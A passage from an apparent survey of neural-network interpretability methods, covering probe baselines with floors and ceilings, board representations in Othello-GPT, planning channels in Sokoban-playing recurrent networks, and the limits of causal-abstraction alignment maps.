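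This is good evidence that later computation uses the relative labels, but it is incomplete because more than half the neurons in that layer had no accurate description of this kind. Describing those neurons may require longer rules than the trees allowed, or they may respond to something outside the list.

### What the input already gives away

Variables that are easy to guess from the input need a check beyond control tasks, which test the probe, and edits, which test whether the network uses the variable. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points.

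The analyst first chooses some simple information, O, that doesn't require the computation in question. The *floor* is the best score that anyone could get by predicting the target from O alone. The *ceiling* is the best possible score from the full input, I. For a numerical target T, they are

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here Var(T) is the variance of the target, and E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that remains once O is known. The difference between the ceiling and the floor is the *headroom*, the range in which a probe can show something beyond the simple information. The share of it that a probe recovers is

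U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the ball's height in *Pong*, the enemy paddle's height is an obvious choice of O. Their 99.6% correlation gives a floor of at least 0.996², or about 0.992. A probe with an R² of 0.99 would fall below this floor, so despite its high score it would not be strong evidence that the network encodes the ball. Ordinary frames leave less than 0.01 of R² above the floor, so they can hardly settle whether it does. Frames from the version of the game in which the enemy paddle stops after returning the ball would leave more room.

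In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly, so the ceiling on accuracy is 1. Garg computed three floors from increasingly detailed summaries of the moves. Knowing only the square's position and the move number gives 0.62. Information about the last four moves raises this to 0.66. The most detailed summary gives about 0.80. It includes who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but not which discs have flipped since.

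The linear probe for black, white and empty scored 0.745, below the third floor. Its share of the headroom is −0.30, so disc placement alone can account for its score. The linear probe for mine, yours and empty scored 0.986. The same summary of the moves gives a floor of 0.81 for these labels, and Garg calculates from the unrounded figures that the probe recovers 92% of the headroom. Reading the board this accurately requires information about the effects of the flips, which the summary leaves out.

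Garg estimated the floors with flexible, nonlinear models, which might be unfair to a linear probe. When Garg used linear models throughout, the floors dropped only to 0.76 and 0.80. Adding the network's activations to the placement summary then lowered the accuracy for black, white and empty by 0.001 and raised it for mine, yours and empty by 0.18.

Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white was 89% accurate and recovered only 45% of the headroom. That share is probably too low, because Garg trained on far fewer positions than Li and colleagues, whose probe was about 98% accurate. With their accuracy and the same floor, the share would be around 90%, as expected if the probe can translate between the two sets of labels.

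Choosing O introduces another judgment by the analyst. The linear black and white probe recovers 33% of the headroom above the crudest floor and none above the most detailed one. Garg notes that a summary with a rough guess at the flips would raise the floor again. The remedy is to publish several floors and to choose them before seeing the probe scores.

The ceiling matters when even the full input leaves the answer uncertain. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, a task that depends on how much the true effects vary from study to study. On unfamiliar data, a probe's R² for a quantity that depends on this variation fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, because the data were less informative. The probe's share of the headroom was 78% before the change and 82% after it, so the network still encoded about as much of the available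 information despite the lower R².

### Places, truth and users

Garg also re-examined three sets of claims about large language models, using floors computed from the wording of the input. Gurnee and Tegmark had reported that Llama-2 models represent where places are and when people lived and events happened. Marks and Tegmark had found directions that separate true statements from false ones. Chen, Wu and colleagues had read users' personal attributes from a chat model's activations.

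| What the probe predicts | Floor from wording | Published probe |
|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.88 to 0.91 |
| Location of places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 to 0.86 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 to 0.36 |
| Dates of historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 to 0.83 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 to 0.75 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
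| User's age | 0.98 | 0.96 to 0.98 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.91 to 0.94 |

The first five rows show R² and the others show accuracy. For places and dates, the ranges cover a smaller and a larger model, and for users they cover two kinds of probe.

The claim about world geography holds up. The spelling of a place's name predicts its location surprisingly well, but the probes recover 70% to 77% of the remaining headroom. For New York City, the scores are no better than borough names and numbers in the text could produce, so they don't establish that the model has a map of the city. The evidence about dates is mixed. For headlines, the larger model's probe recovers 54% of the headroom and the smaller one's only 21%.

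How strongly the results suggest that a probe detects truth depends on the test. In the datasets of statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, wording alone predicts whether a statement is true with 97% to 99% accuracy, so a high probe score there is weak evidence. But a probe trained on those statements also recognized correct Spanish–English translations 97% of the time, while the wording-based model did no better than chance. Wording is a much harder way to explain this transfer to a new subject. Probes didn't always transfer, however. A probe trained only on "larger than" statements correctly classified 7% of "smaller than" statements in one model and 55% in another.

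The user probes did worst, scoring no better, within the margin of error, than a simple word-counting model. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with assigned attributes, and the text itself revealed those attributes. Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal model of the user. Settling the question would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal those attributes.

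Garg set the ceiling at 1 in these language-model tests because there was no way to estimate it, which can make the probes' share of the headroom look too small. Better wording-based models could raise the floors and lower the share. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the large differences between the rows. Neither indicates whether the models use the information.

### Variables nobody thought to test

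An analyst can show that a layer encodes a chosen variable in an accessible form if a simple probe scores well above the baseline and the experiment includes a suitable control. The finding isn't an artifact, because a different network could have failed the same test. But it doesn't show that the network computes with that variable, since a closely related one might pass just as easily.

Low scores are harder to interpret. The network may lack the variable, or it may encode the same information under a different description, as Othello-GPT did. No one could have inferred the labels "mine" and "yours" from the flat 75% score. Nanda had to find them by studying neurons before anyone could train a probe to confirm them. Nanda and colleagues later tested another label, whether the latest move had flipped a disc, and a linear probe found that too. They describe this result as unexpected, since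 a list of the squares' current states doesn't include which discs were just flipped.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tried to avoid such labels. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello moves and looked for a linear map that would align one model's activations with another's. The best matches were very close, even when the procedure had no information about which positions corresponded. They consider this stronger evidence for an internal board than probing. The match does suggest that the models learned something in common, but it doesn't identify what on its own. All of them learned from the same kinds of move sequences, so they could share statistical patterns as well as a board.

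A complete list of squares also leaves out things one might want to know. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) point out in *From States to Dynamics* that a network can pass board-state probes without following the rules consistently. They cite work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games, which accepts a move after one opening and rejects it after another that leads to the same board. Cao and colleagues therefore probed for the rules, and found that linear probes could distinguish legal moves from illegal ones and tell apart three kinds of violation. They also tried a measure based on how far the activations move from one turn to the next. This measure needs no labeled violations, although people still chose to compare it with legality. It ranked a random illegal move above a random legal one about 68% of the time, where chance is 50%.

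Every other probe also tests for a variable that someone had to think of first. Researchers have probed for the future moves of an agent in the puzzle game *Sokoban*, and for whether two patches of an image belong to the same object. A *Pong* agent might encode the height at which the ball will reach its paddle rather than the ball's present height. The two heights are often similar, so a probe for the present height could be fairly accurate, and an analyst who used only that probe would report that the network encodes the ball's position imperfectly.

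## A worked case: plans in a Sokoban-playing network

In *Sokoban*, the player pushes boxes around a small walled board until every box is on a target. The player can't pull a box or push two at once, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Good play depends on what will happen many moves later.

Two teams, with one researcher in common, have looked for plans inside networks that play Sokoban. The first team chose concepts and tested whether the network encoded them. The second examined the network's parts and tried to work out what each one encoded. We can therefore compare the designer's list with one drawn from the network.

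Both teams studied a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A DRC has no built-in simulator for trying out moves in advance. Yet it solves more levels when researchers make it stand still for a few steps at the start, which suggests that the extra computation helps it plan.

The version in both studies has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Its activations keep the shape of the board, with 32 numbers for every square in each layer. A *channel* is the grid made by taking the same one of those 32 numbers at every square, and it lines up roughly with the board. The three layers have 96 channels in all. At each update, the network combines a square's numbers with those of its neighbors, using the same weights at every square, and adds a summary of the whole board.

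### Two concepts for every square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, reasoned that what happens to a square in *Sokoban* depends mostly on its neighbors. A network that plans might therefore do so square by square. They chose two concepts:

- **Agent approach direction:** whether the agent will step onto this square again and, if so, from which side it will next arrive.
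- **Box push direction:** whether the agent will push a box off this square again and, if so, which way the next push will go.

Each concept has five possible labels: up, down, left, right and never. The labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after the level ended.

They trained linear probes to predict a square's label from its 32 activations in one layer. Most squares have the label "never", which makes plain accuracy misleading, so they used macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five labels. The F1 score for a label is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with that label and seldom applies it to others. A perfect probe has a macro F1 of 1, and one that always predicts "never" has less than 0.2.

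For comparison, they trained probes on the raw observation, which gives only the contents of each square, such as a wall, a box or a target. Averaging the published scores for the five labels gives these results, with ranges across the three layers:

| What the probe receives | Agent approach | Box push |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at one square | 0.80 to 0.86 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Raw observation of one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
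| Activations in a 3-by-3 patch | 0.88 to 0.90 | 0.94 to 0.95 |
| Raw observation of a 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The larger patch roughly doubles the scores from the raw observation but adds little to the scores from the activations. The network therefore seems to store most of what it encodes about a square's future at that square.

The comparison shows that the probes weren't computing the plan from the square's contents. But the test is lenient, because a square's activations can contain information from the whole board, while the comparison probe receives only a small patch. A stricter baseline, of the kind Garg recommends, would be a simple rule such as "every box takes the shortest route to the nearest target", which might predict many of the pushes in easy levels.

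### Concepts that fitted less well

Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores a sequence of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead, using all the activations in a layer. These probes had 64 times as many weights as the single-square ones but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The researchers concluded that the network doesn't plan in this form, but the result rules out only a sequence that a linear probe could read.

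Another test removed the directions from the labels, which then recorded only whether the agent would step onto a square again or push a box off it. Scores rose only slightly. If the network had encoded the route without the directions, the simpler labels should have scored much higher than the original ones.

The researchers then reversed the two concepts, probing for the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the direction from which a box arrives. With single-square probes, scores fell moderately for the agent and slightly for boxes. These tests make the original concepts more convincing, because the same method gave lower scores for reasonable alternatives.

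### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the network uses the two concepts, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent takes by default, and a long one. They tried to make the agent take the long route with the kind of edit that Nanda and colleagues used on Othello-GPT, which adds a probe's vector for a label to the activations at a chosen square. Bush and colleagues added the vector for "never" along the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They used 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for a box's route, making each set from 25 designs by rotation and reflection. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size.

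| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random control | Box's route | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rate for random vectors was often about a third, but it varied widely between vectors. Some of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the activations along the short route, whatever the added vector encodes. When the researchers left out the "never" edits and kept only the direction, success fell much further for the agent's route than for the box's.

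Results from another set of levels are harder to explain as disruption. In these levels, a box sits beside a target at the mouth of a corridor, and a second box and target are at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocks the corridor. The agent solved none of these 200 levels without extra thinking time. Editing the activations to encode a step into the corridor, or a push that moves the first box out of the way, let it solve levels it had always failed.

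The results in these levels varied by layer. In the second layer, the edit to the agent's path was highly successful, but the edit to the box's push did no better than a random vector, even though probes decoded the push most accurately in that layer. As in the Othello networks, a high probe score was a poor predictor of where an edit would work.

### Reading the channels one by one

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained another DRC with three layers and probed it for similar concepts. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, then examined all 96 of its channels. They watched when each channel became active, proposed a label, and tested their labels with predictions and interventions. A typical label is "active on squares from which the agent will push a box down". They sorted the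 channels into these groups:

| What the channels encode | Number |
|---|---|
| Box moves in one direction | 20 |
| Agent moves in one direction | 10 |
| Moves in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next action | 8 |
| Mainly targets, with some boxes and the agent | 8 |
| No label | 21 |

The first three groups together contain 59 *path channels*, which the researchers believe hold the plan. To test this, they replaced a group's activations with new ones computed from the previous observation alone. This erased anything the group had stored from earlier steps but left its immediate computations in place.

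Erasing the stored information in the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The path group is larger, so the researchers also tried random sets of 37 path channels, and the loss was still 41.3%. This is good evidence that the path channels hold most of the plan, though the 10.5% loss means the others store something useful too. The test doesn't measure how much a channel matters overall. The next-action channels, for example, are essential for choosing a move but may need to store little information.

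The researchers also edited the channels to make the agent choose a different move, and compared the results with those from the 2024 probes:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Next-action channels that cover the whole board | 99.7% |
| Box-move channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-move channels | 53.2% |
| Box-move probe | 82.5% |
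| Agent-move probe | 20.7% |

These scores are generous. For the probes, the 2024 study tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without obviously getting a box stuck. When it counted each direction separately, the average success rates were 49.3% for boxes and 7.1% for the agent.

For boxes, the channels did only slightly better than the probe, and the margins of error overlap. Someone who started with the right concept could therefore steer the boxes almost as well as someone who had inspected every channel. For the agent's moves, the channels did far better. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the probes gave weight to the path channels but also to channels that merely correlate with the plan. They attribute the channels' modest 53.2% to the agent-move channels affecting the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, since the test also included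 cases where it was.

### What the chosen concepts left out

The box-push concept closely matches the 20 box-move channels. The agent concept matches less closely, because Bush and colleagues chose the direction of arrival, while the agent-move channels are labelled by the direction of departure. Shifting the grid by one square turns one description into the other, since a move up from one square is also a move up onto the square above. Many of the channels are offset from the board by a square or two, and the 2025 study had to correct for this. A probe that reads every channel at the same square can't do so.

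A more important difference is that the network separates near moves from distant ones. Suppose the agent will push one box right across a square on move 5 and another down across the same square on move 20. The box-push concept allows only one label per square, so the label is "right" until move 5 and "down" afterward. The network can encode both pushes from the start, with "right" in a short-term channel and "down" in a long-term one. While the first push is pending, the short-term "right" channel suppresses the short-term "down" channel. After that push, the suppression ends and "down" passes from the long-term channel to the short-term one.

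The short-term channels mainly cover the next 10 steps, and the long-term channels roughly steps 10 to 50. Relabeling the chosen concept could not recover this split, because a single label for the next push cannot also record the push after it.

The labels also leave out how strongly a channel is active, which helps determine the route a box takes. When a box has two possible routes, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other until only the strongest stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections between these channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

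The researchers then wrote two unfinished routes for a box into the activations, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes were two squares short of the target, the longer one won because it arrived with a stronger activation. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one was two squares short, the shorter one won. The network normally finds short routes because they reach the target sooner, but in this test it didn't compare their total lengths. A probe for the direction of the next push could identify the winning route but not show why it won.

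The channels otherwise confirmed what the chosen concepts had suggested. Bush and colleagues had watched the decoded plans grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, and proposed that the network searches in both directions. The 2025 study found weights that do this by copying a direction's activation to the next square ahead or behind. When a route runs into a wall, a negative activation spreads back along the route and erases it. The researchers tested this by making the negative activations positive, which prevented the erasure in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones.

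### The channels without a label

About a fifth of the channels have no label, and the paper is inconsistent about how much they matter. A table in the appendix calls them "not very useful", while the main text says that they are sometimes important and seem to play a part in harder levels. The notes on individual channels contain many question marks. In one channel, for example, the activation at a single square rises steadily during the second half of a level, and the researchers can't tell whether it tracks time or the expected reward.

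Even a labeled channel contains more than its label describes. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict every channel's activations from 17 hand-chosen variables: 5 for the current state of the board and 12 for future moves. The average correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.66 in box-move channels, 0.51 in agent-move channels and 0.40 in unlabeled ones. Even at 0.66, the variables account for less than half of the variation. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because their simple formula can't represent a route that strengthens gradually or one that the network later rejects.

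The channel labels are also human descriptions, but the researchers went through every channel, so they could count the ones they failed to explain. Probe scores don't provide such a count, so Bush and colleagues could have obtained the same excellent scores whether the network had 21 unexplained channels or none.

### Different copies, the same grid

The two lists come from different trained networks. Bush and colleagues trained theirs for 250 million steps on an 8-by-8 board, using a seven-way code for the contents of each square. The network in the Taufeeque studies trained for 2 billion steps on 10-by-10 color images, which included the outer walls and had one pixel per square. The 2025 paper says that the probes in both earlier studies combined information from its path channels. For Bush and colleagues' network, this is an inference from a similar network.

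Further training runs make that inference more plausible. Taufeeque and colleagues applied an automatic search to four more copies of their network and found short-term and long-term path channels in all of them. But the search looked only for channels that predict future moves, so it could show that known types recur but couldn't find new ones.

All these networks also have activations laid out like the board, so a square-by-square concept has an obvious place to be stored, while a sequence such as "left, left, up" does not. This may be part of the reason the chosen concepts did so well and the sequence of future actions did so badly. But the layout alone doesn't explain the high scores. When Bush and colleagues trained new probes at successive points in the network's training, the later probes scored higher, although the architecture stayed the same.

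They also found the two concepts in a ResNet, a common type of image network. This ResNet never shrank the image, so its activations also kept the shape of the board. They expect that single-square probes won't suit many agents whose activations lack this layout.

Even with the grid, the concepts didn't transfer well to another game. In *Mini PacMan*, where the agent eats food in a maze and avoids ghosts, Bush and colleagues found little sign that a DRC encoded the agent's approach direction. After some experimenting, they got better results by probing for the squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. But the decoded paths often seemed to lead to a particular pill or edible ghost, however far away it was, so the 16-step limit didn't fit them well. The researchers describe the concepts they probed for as "mere correlates" of the ones the agent plans with.

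A recent experiment suggests how much depends on choosing suitable concepts. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave AI systems a trained box-pushing agent and asked whether it forms plans, without telling them what Bush and colleagues had found. Teams of AI agents in a research environment called Station recovered 75.8% of the original findings on average. They generally probed for similar concepts but did not discover that the box-pushing agent searches in both directions. Their agreement with the original study may not be fully independent, since the paper could have been in the language models' training data.

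Other AI systems recovered only 6.1% to 19.2% of the findings, and almost none of those about how the plans form or how to change them. Du and Chung conclude from the research records that these systems chose early on to probe for unsuitable things, which held back their later work.

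## Matching a hand-written causal model to a network

The edits to the Sokoban networks tested one concept at a time. *Causal abstraction* tests the more ambitious claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm and represents each of the algorithm's variables in its activations. Researchers write a short algorithm using variables they have chosen, look for those variables in the network, and check whether changing one has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. Most of this work uses small classifiers and language models, but the method would apply equally to a policy.

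### Swapping one variable between two inputs

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, used a puzzle from psychology called hierarchical equality. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true and (A, B, C, C) is false. A natural algorithm is:

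L = (w matches x)

R = (y matches z)

answer = (L equals R)

A network can give the right answers without computing L or R. We can test whether it computes L using a base input, (A, B, C, D), and a source input, (E, E, F, F). The correct answer to both is "true". But if we run the algorithm on the base input and give L its value from the source input, L is true and R is false, so the answer becomes "false".

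An *interchange intervention* makes the same swap in the network. The researcher runs the network on both inputs, copies the activations that supposedly hold L from the source run into the base run, and then runs the later layers. If those activations hold L, the network should now answer "false", an answer it would not give for either input alone.

*Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps after which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. In this task, the answers still match about half the time after a swap with no effect, so chance level is 50%.

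### Finding a variable by rotation

Earlier studies assumed that each variable had its own group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show how this can go wrong with a network of two neurons that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Suppose the base input is p = 0, q = 1 and the source input is p = 1, q = 1. Swapping in the source's p should change the output to "true". To test the guess that h₁ holds p, we copy the source's h₁ (0.60) and keep the base's h₂ (0.94). The sum is 1.54, so the network still outputs "false".

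But h₁ and h₂ are p and q rotated by 20 degrees. If we undo the rotation, swap the first coordinate and rotate back, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. They add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

The rotation is an *alignment map*, a function that translates a network's activations into the variables of the hand-written algorithm. *Distributed alignment search* keeps the network fixed and trains the rotation to make the network's answers after each swap match the algorithm's. The researcher still picks the algorithm, the layer and the number of coordinates for each variable.

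Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network to solve hierarchical equality perfectly and compared three algorithms that also solve it. With 16 neurons in each layer and eight coordinates per variable, the accuracies were:

| Variables in the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100% | 57% | 50% |
| Whether the left pair matches | 90% | 56% | 50% |
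| Which object comes first | 52% | 53% | 51% |

With a rotation, the algorithm that compares both pairs fit the first layer perfectly, whereas its best accuracy without one was 73%. The algorithm that only remembers the first object stayed near chance, so the method could reject an algorithm that gives all the right answers. These results are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to train the rotations.

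A hand-written model can score perfectly even when the network doesn't store the variable it proposes. Geiger and colleagues also studied a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Their algorithm had a variable for whether the first word implies the second, and the match scored 100%. But a further rotation split the activations matched to that variable into parts that held the identity of each word, with 97% to 98% accuracy. They conclude that the model had stored the two words rather than the relation between them. On the equality network, the same check gave only chance accuracy.

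### Why an unrestricted map fits any algorithm

A rotation is a very limited map. The definition of causal abstraction requires only a reversible one, so that the researcher can translate activations into variables, make a swap and translate back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no further limits on the map, every algorithm for a task fits every network that meets five conditions:

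- It is possible to list all the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, for each possible answer, some set of activations makes the network give that answer.
- The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network answers every input correctly.

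They argue that these conditions are realistic, and they prove that a transformer with random weights meets the second condition with probability 1, ignoring rounding.

The proof builds a map that works like a lookup table. Suppose we want one coordinate to hold L and have one spare. We number the inputs, so that (A, B, C, D) is 1 and (E, E, F, F) is 2, and map their activations to (1, 1) and (2, 2). Each coordinate then identifies the whole input. Swapping the source's first coordinate, 2, into the base's pair gives (2, 1), which no ordinary input produces, so we can choose which activations it maps back to. We can look up from the 2 that the source's left pair matches, and from the 1 that the base's right pair doesn't. The algorithm's output for that combination is "false", so we choose activations that make the network output "false". There are always enough unused activations to give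 each mixed pair its own, which keeps the map reversible.

The objects are compared only in the table. The network just needs to keep its inputs distinct, answer them correctly without intervention, and be able to produce each answer.

This is the clearest case of an artifact as defined in the first section. The result is 100% whether the network compares both pairs, remembers the first object or uses a method nobody has thought of. A *Pong* policy that follows the enemy paddle would fit the algorithm "follow the ball" just as well on any set of frames where the two rules choose the same moves and the other conditions hold.

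### Fitting networks that have learned nothing

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained increasingly powerful maps, the strongest of which were reversible neural networks. On the hierarchical equality task, rotations again fit the early layers much better than the third. With the more powerful maps, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent finding about where the network makes its comparisons disappeared. The most powerful map still reached over 80% accuracy on a network with random weights.

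The other main test used Pythia language models. Each sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm's one variable records the order of the names. With a powerful map, this algorithm reached 100% on models with random weights. It also fit the two smallest models after training, although they never learned the task.

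Training reduced how powerful the map had to be. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer map fit the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers fit perfectly only later, and rotations came close only once training was complete.

Even the powerful maps failed on one algorithm, which remembers the first object in the equality task. Accuracy stayed at about 50%, although the theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists. Sutter and colleagues could fit 1,000 training examples with over 99% accuracy, but with 1.28 million examples they never got above 55%, even on the training data. The likely reason is that the network had moved inputs that agree on both comparisons very close together. In the first layer, the closest pair that agreed was about 20 times closer together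 than the closest pair that disagreed, compared with about twice as close before the network processed them. The failure therefore reflects something about the network, because a limited map has trouble recovering distinctions that the network has nearly erased.

### Restricting the maps

The most direct response is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, which assumes that networks store their variables linearly. Many do, as with the "mine" and "yours" labels in Othello, but researchers have found exceptions, including small recurrent networks that store a sequence in nested layers like an onion.

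Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a thought experiment about an ordinary English language model with one added neuron. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman, but it connects to nothing later, so the model behaves exactly as before. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into a single coordinate. Swapping that coordinate between a sentence about a man and one about a woman can then change "is" to "are", as though the subject's gender determined the verb's number.

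The researchers found maps of this kind in a real model for the same absurd rule. They also found one for a variable that a researcher might seriously propose, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so replacing the first sum's carry value with the second's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce such changes in Llama 3.1 8B, but a rotation followed by a more general linear map on just two coordinates could.

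To test whether the model normally relied on those two coordinates, the researchers erased them. The model's accuracy at addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while erasing random pairs of coordinates left it at 99.1% on average. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but the result is strong evidence that the coordinates could control the answer without being needed to compute it. *Parasite Features* also proves that rotations can create such false matches, though under stricter conditions. Researchers should therefore pair a swap with an erasure test wherever the model can already do the task.

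### Untrained networks and new inputs

Another safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained network and see how much of the accuracy remains. Geiger and colleagues did this in 2023. Rotations never beat chance on small random networks, but accuracy rose when the hidden layers were much wider than the input. Like control tasks for probes, this comparison measures how much accuracy the map can achieve on its own.

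Comparing a trained network with an untrained one assumes that the untrained network is a fair baseline, but training can change how easy a network is to fit for unrelated reasons. The smallest Pythia models, for example, were harder to fit after training than before. The comparison may also miss false matches like the carry, which depend on a direction that steers the answer, because a trained network may have such a direction when an untrained one doesn't.

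In the main language experiment, the test sentences were new but used names from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues also ran a stricter test, using separate sets of names for training and testing. In that test, even the powerful maps no longer fit the random network, but a powerful map still fit the trained network perfectly and a rotation fit it fairly well. The maps' earlier fit to the random network apparently depended on the particular names used in training.

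Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, make this kind of test central to their answer to the theorem. They connect the theorem to an older dispute, in which the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that claims that an object carries out a computation become trivial if any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed. David Chalmers replied that the object's parts must also have the same causal relations as the parts of the computation. The theorem strengthens the triviality argument because its maps meet causal requirements of this sort.

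Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, with unrestricted maps, the network implements every such algorithm, in the minimal sense that someone could control it through the algorithm's variables. They deny that every implementation is a good explanation. In one of their examples, a circuit for hierarchical equality has two parts. One checks whether the left pair matches, and the other computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Nothing in the circuit compares the right pair. A reversible translation can still supply R by defining it as "the left pair's result equals the final answer", which is true exactly when the right pair matches. But changing L while keeping R fixed then requires replacing the workings of both parts.

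People usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases they haven't observed, or after further training. A child who solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing each pair should also solve it with arrows. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect a map to support such predictions only if its variables are native to how the system works. This seems the best of the replies, since a lookup table has no entries for new objects. But it assumes that the experimenter can say which new inputs belong to the same task. It also assumes that the test inputs are different enough, and new sentences with old names were not.

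### Several algorithms in one small network

One could also prefer the simplest map that fits. The Pythia results give this some support, since simpler maps were enough as the model learned the task. This preference assumes that networks store variables in a simple form and that we can weigh simplicity against accuracy. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh them, and none came out of the older debate about how powerful a probe should be.

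Preferring simpler causal models may still leave more than one answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be broken into simpler logical steps in many ways. For example, one can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or check whether only the first is true or only the second is.

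The network was small enough to search exhaustively, without a learned rotation or neural-network map. The researchers matched the steps of two algorithms to groups of neurons. Both algorithms fit with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 ways. Starting from the network instead, they found 85 parts that could each compute XOR on their own, with an average of 536 consistent readings per part.

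When Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on other small networks, fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match between an algorithm and groups of neurons. The median number of matches grew from 8 to 3,700 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. The median fell when a network had to compute several logical functions at once, at least up to four, perhaps because less of the network was idle. Large networks with many tasks might therefore be less ambiguous, but nobody can search them exhaustively. Preferring simpler explanations, or those with the fewest components, did not narrow the choice to one in their experiments.

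*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even if a network and an algorithm agree under all corresponding interventions, that agreement may not show where the network represents each variable.

### Can several decompositions be true at once?

The philosopher W. V. Quine described a similar problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Further questions don't help, because the linguist can adjust the translation of other words, such as "same", to make each reading fit. Quine concluded that several translation manuals could fit everything the speaker does, and that there is no further fact about which one is right.

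An alignment map is also a kind of translation manual, and the theorem shows that a sufficiently flexible one can always be made to fit the evidence. But Quine's linguist could observe only behavior and circumstances, while a researcher can erase parts of a network, retrain it, or give it any input. Some apparent underdetermination therefore comes from running too few tests. For example, the carry variable passed the swap test but did badly on erasure.

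In "Real Patterns" (1991), Daniel Dennett is more optimistic about having several descriptions. He argued that a pattern is real if it lets someone describe the data more briefly than by listing every detail. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, one can predict a great deal by talking about "gliders" that move across the grid, although the rules mention only cells. Two people may describe the same data with different patterns, one simpler and the other more accurate, and both patterns can be real.

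By this standard, the lookup table in the theorem is a poor candidate. It needs an entry for each combination of inputs, so it is no more compact than a list of the answers. A simple algorithm that fits a network imperfectly may do better. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that one can always get a perfect fit by building the network's mistakes into the algorithm. The simpler algorithm may still explain more, and it lets us describe the exceptions as mistakes.

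Williams and colleagues take a similar view of decompositions and add that the best one may depend on whether the researcher wants to control a network's outputs, understand how it generalizes or detect deception. This pluralism works well when the descriptions are at different levels, such as a Sokoban network's plan and the weights that extend it, or when they can be converted into each other, like those of the two *Pong* analysts.

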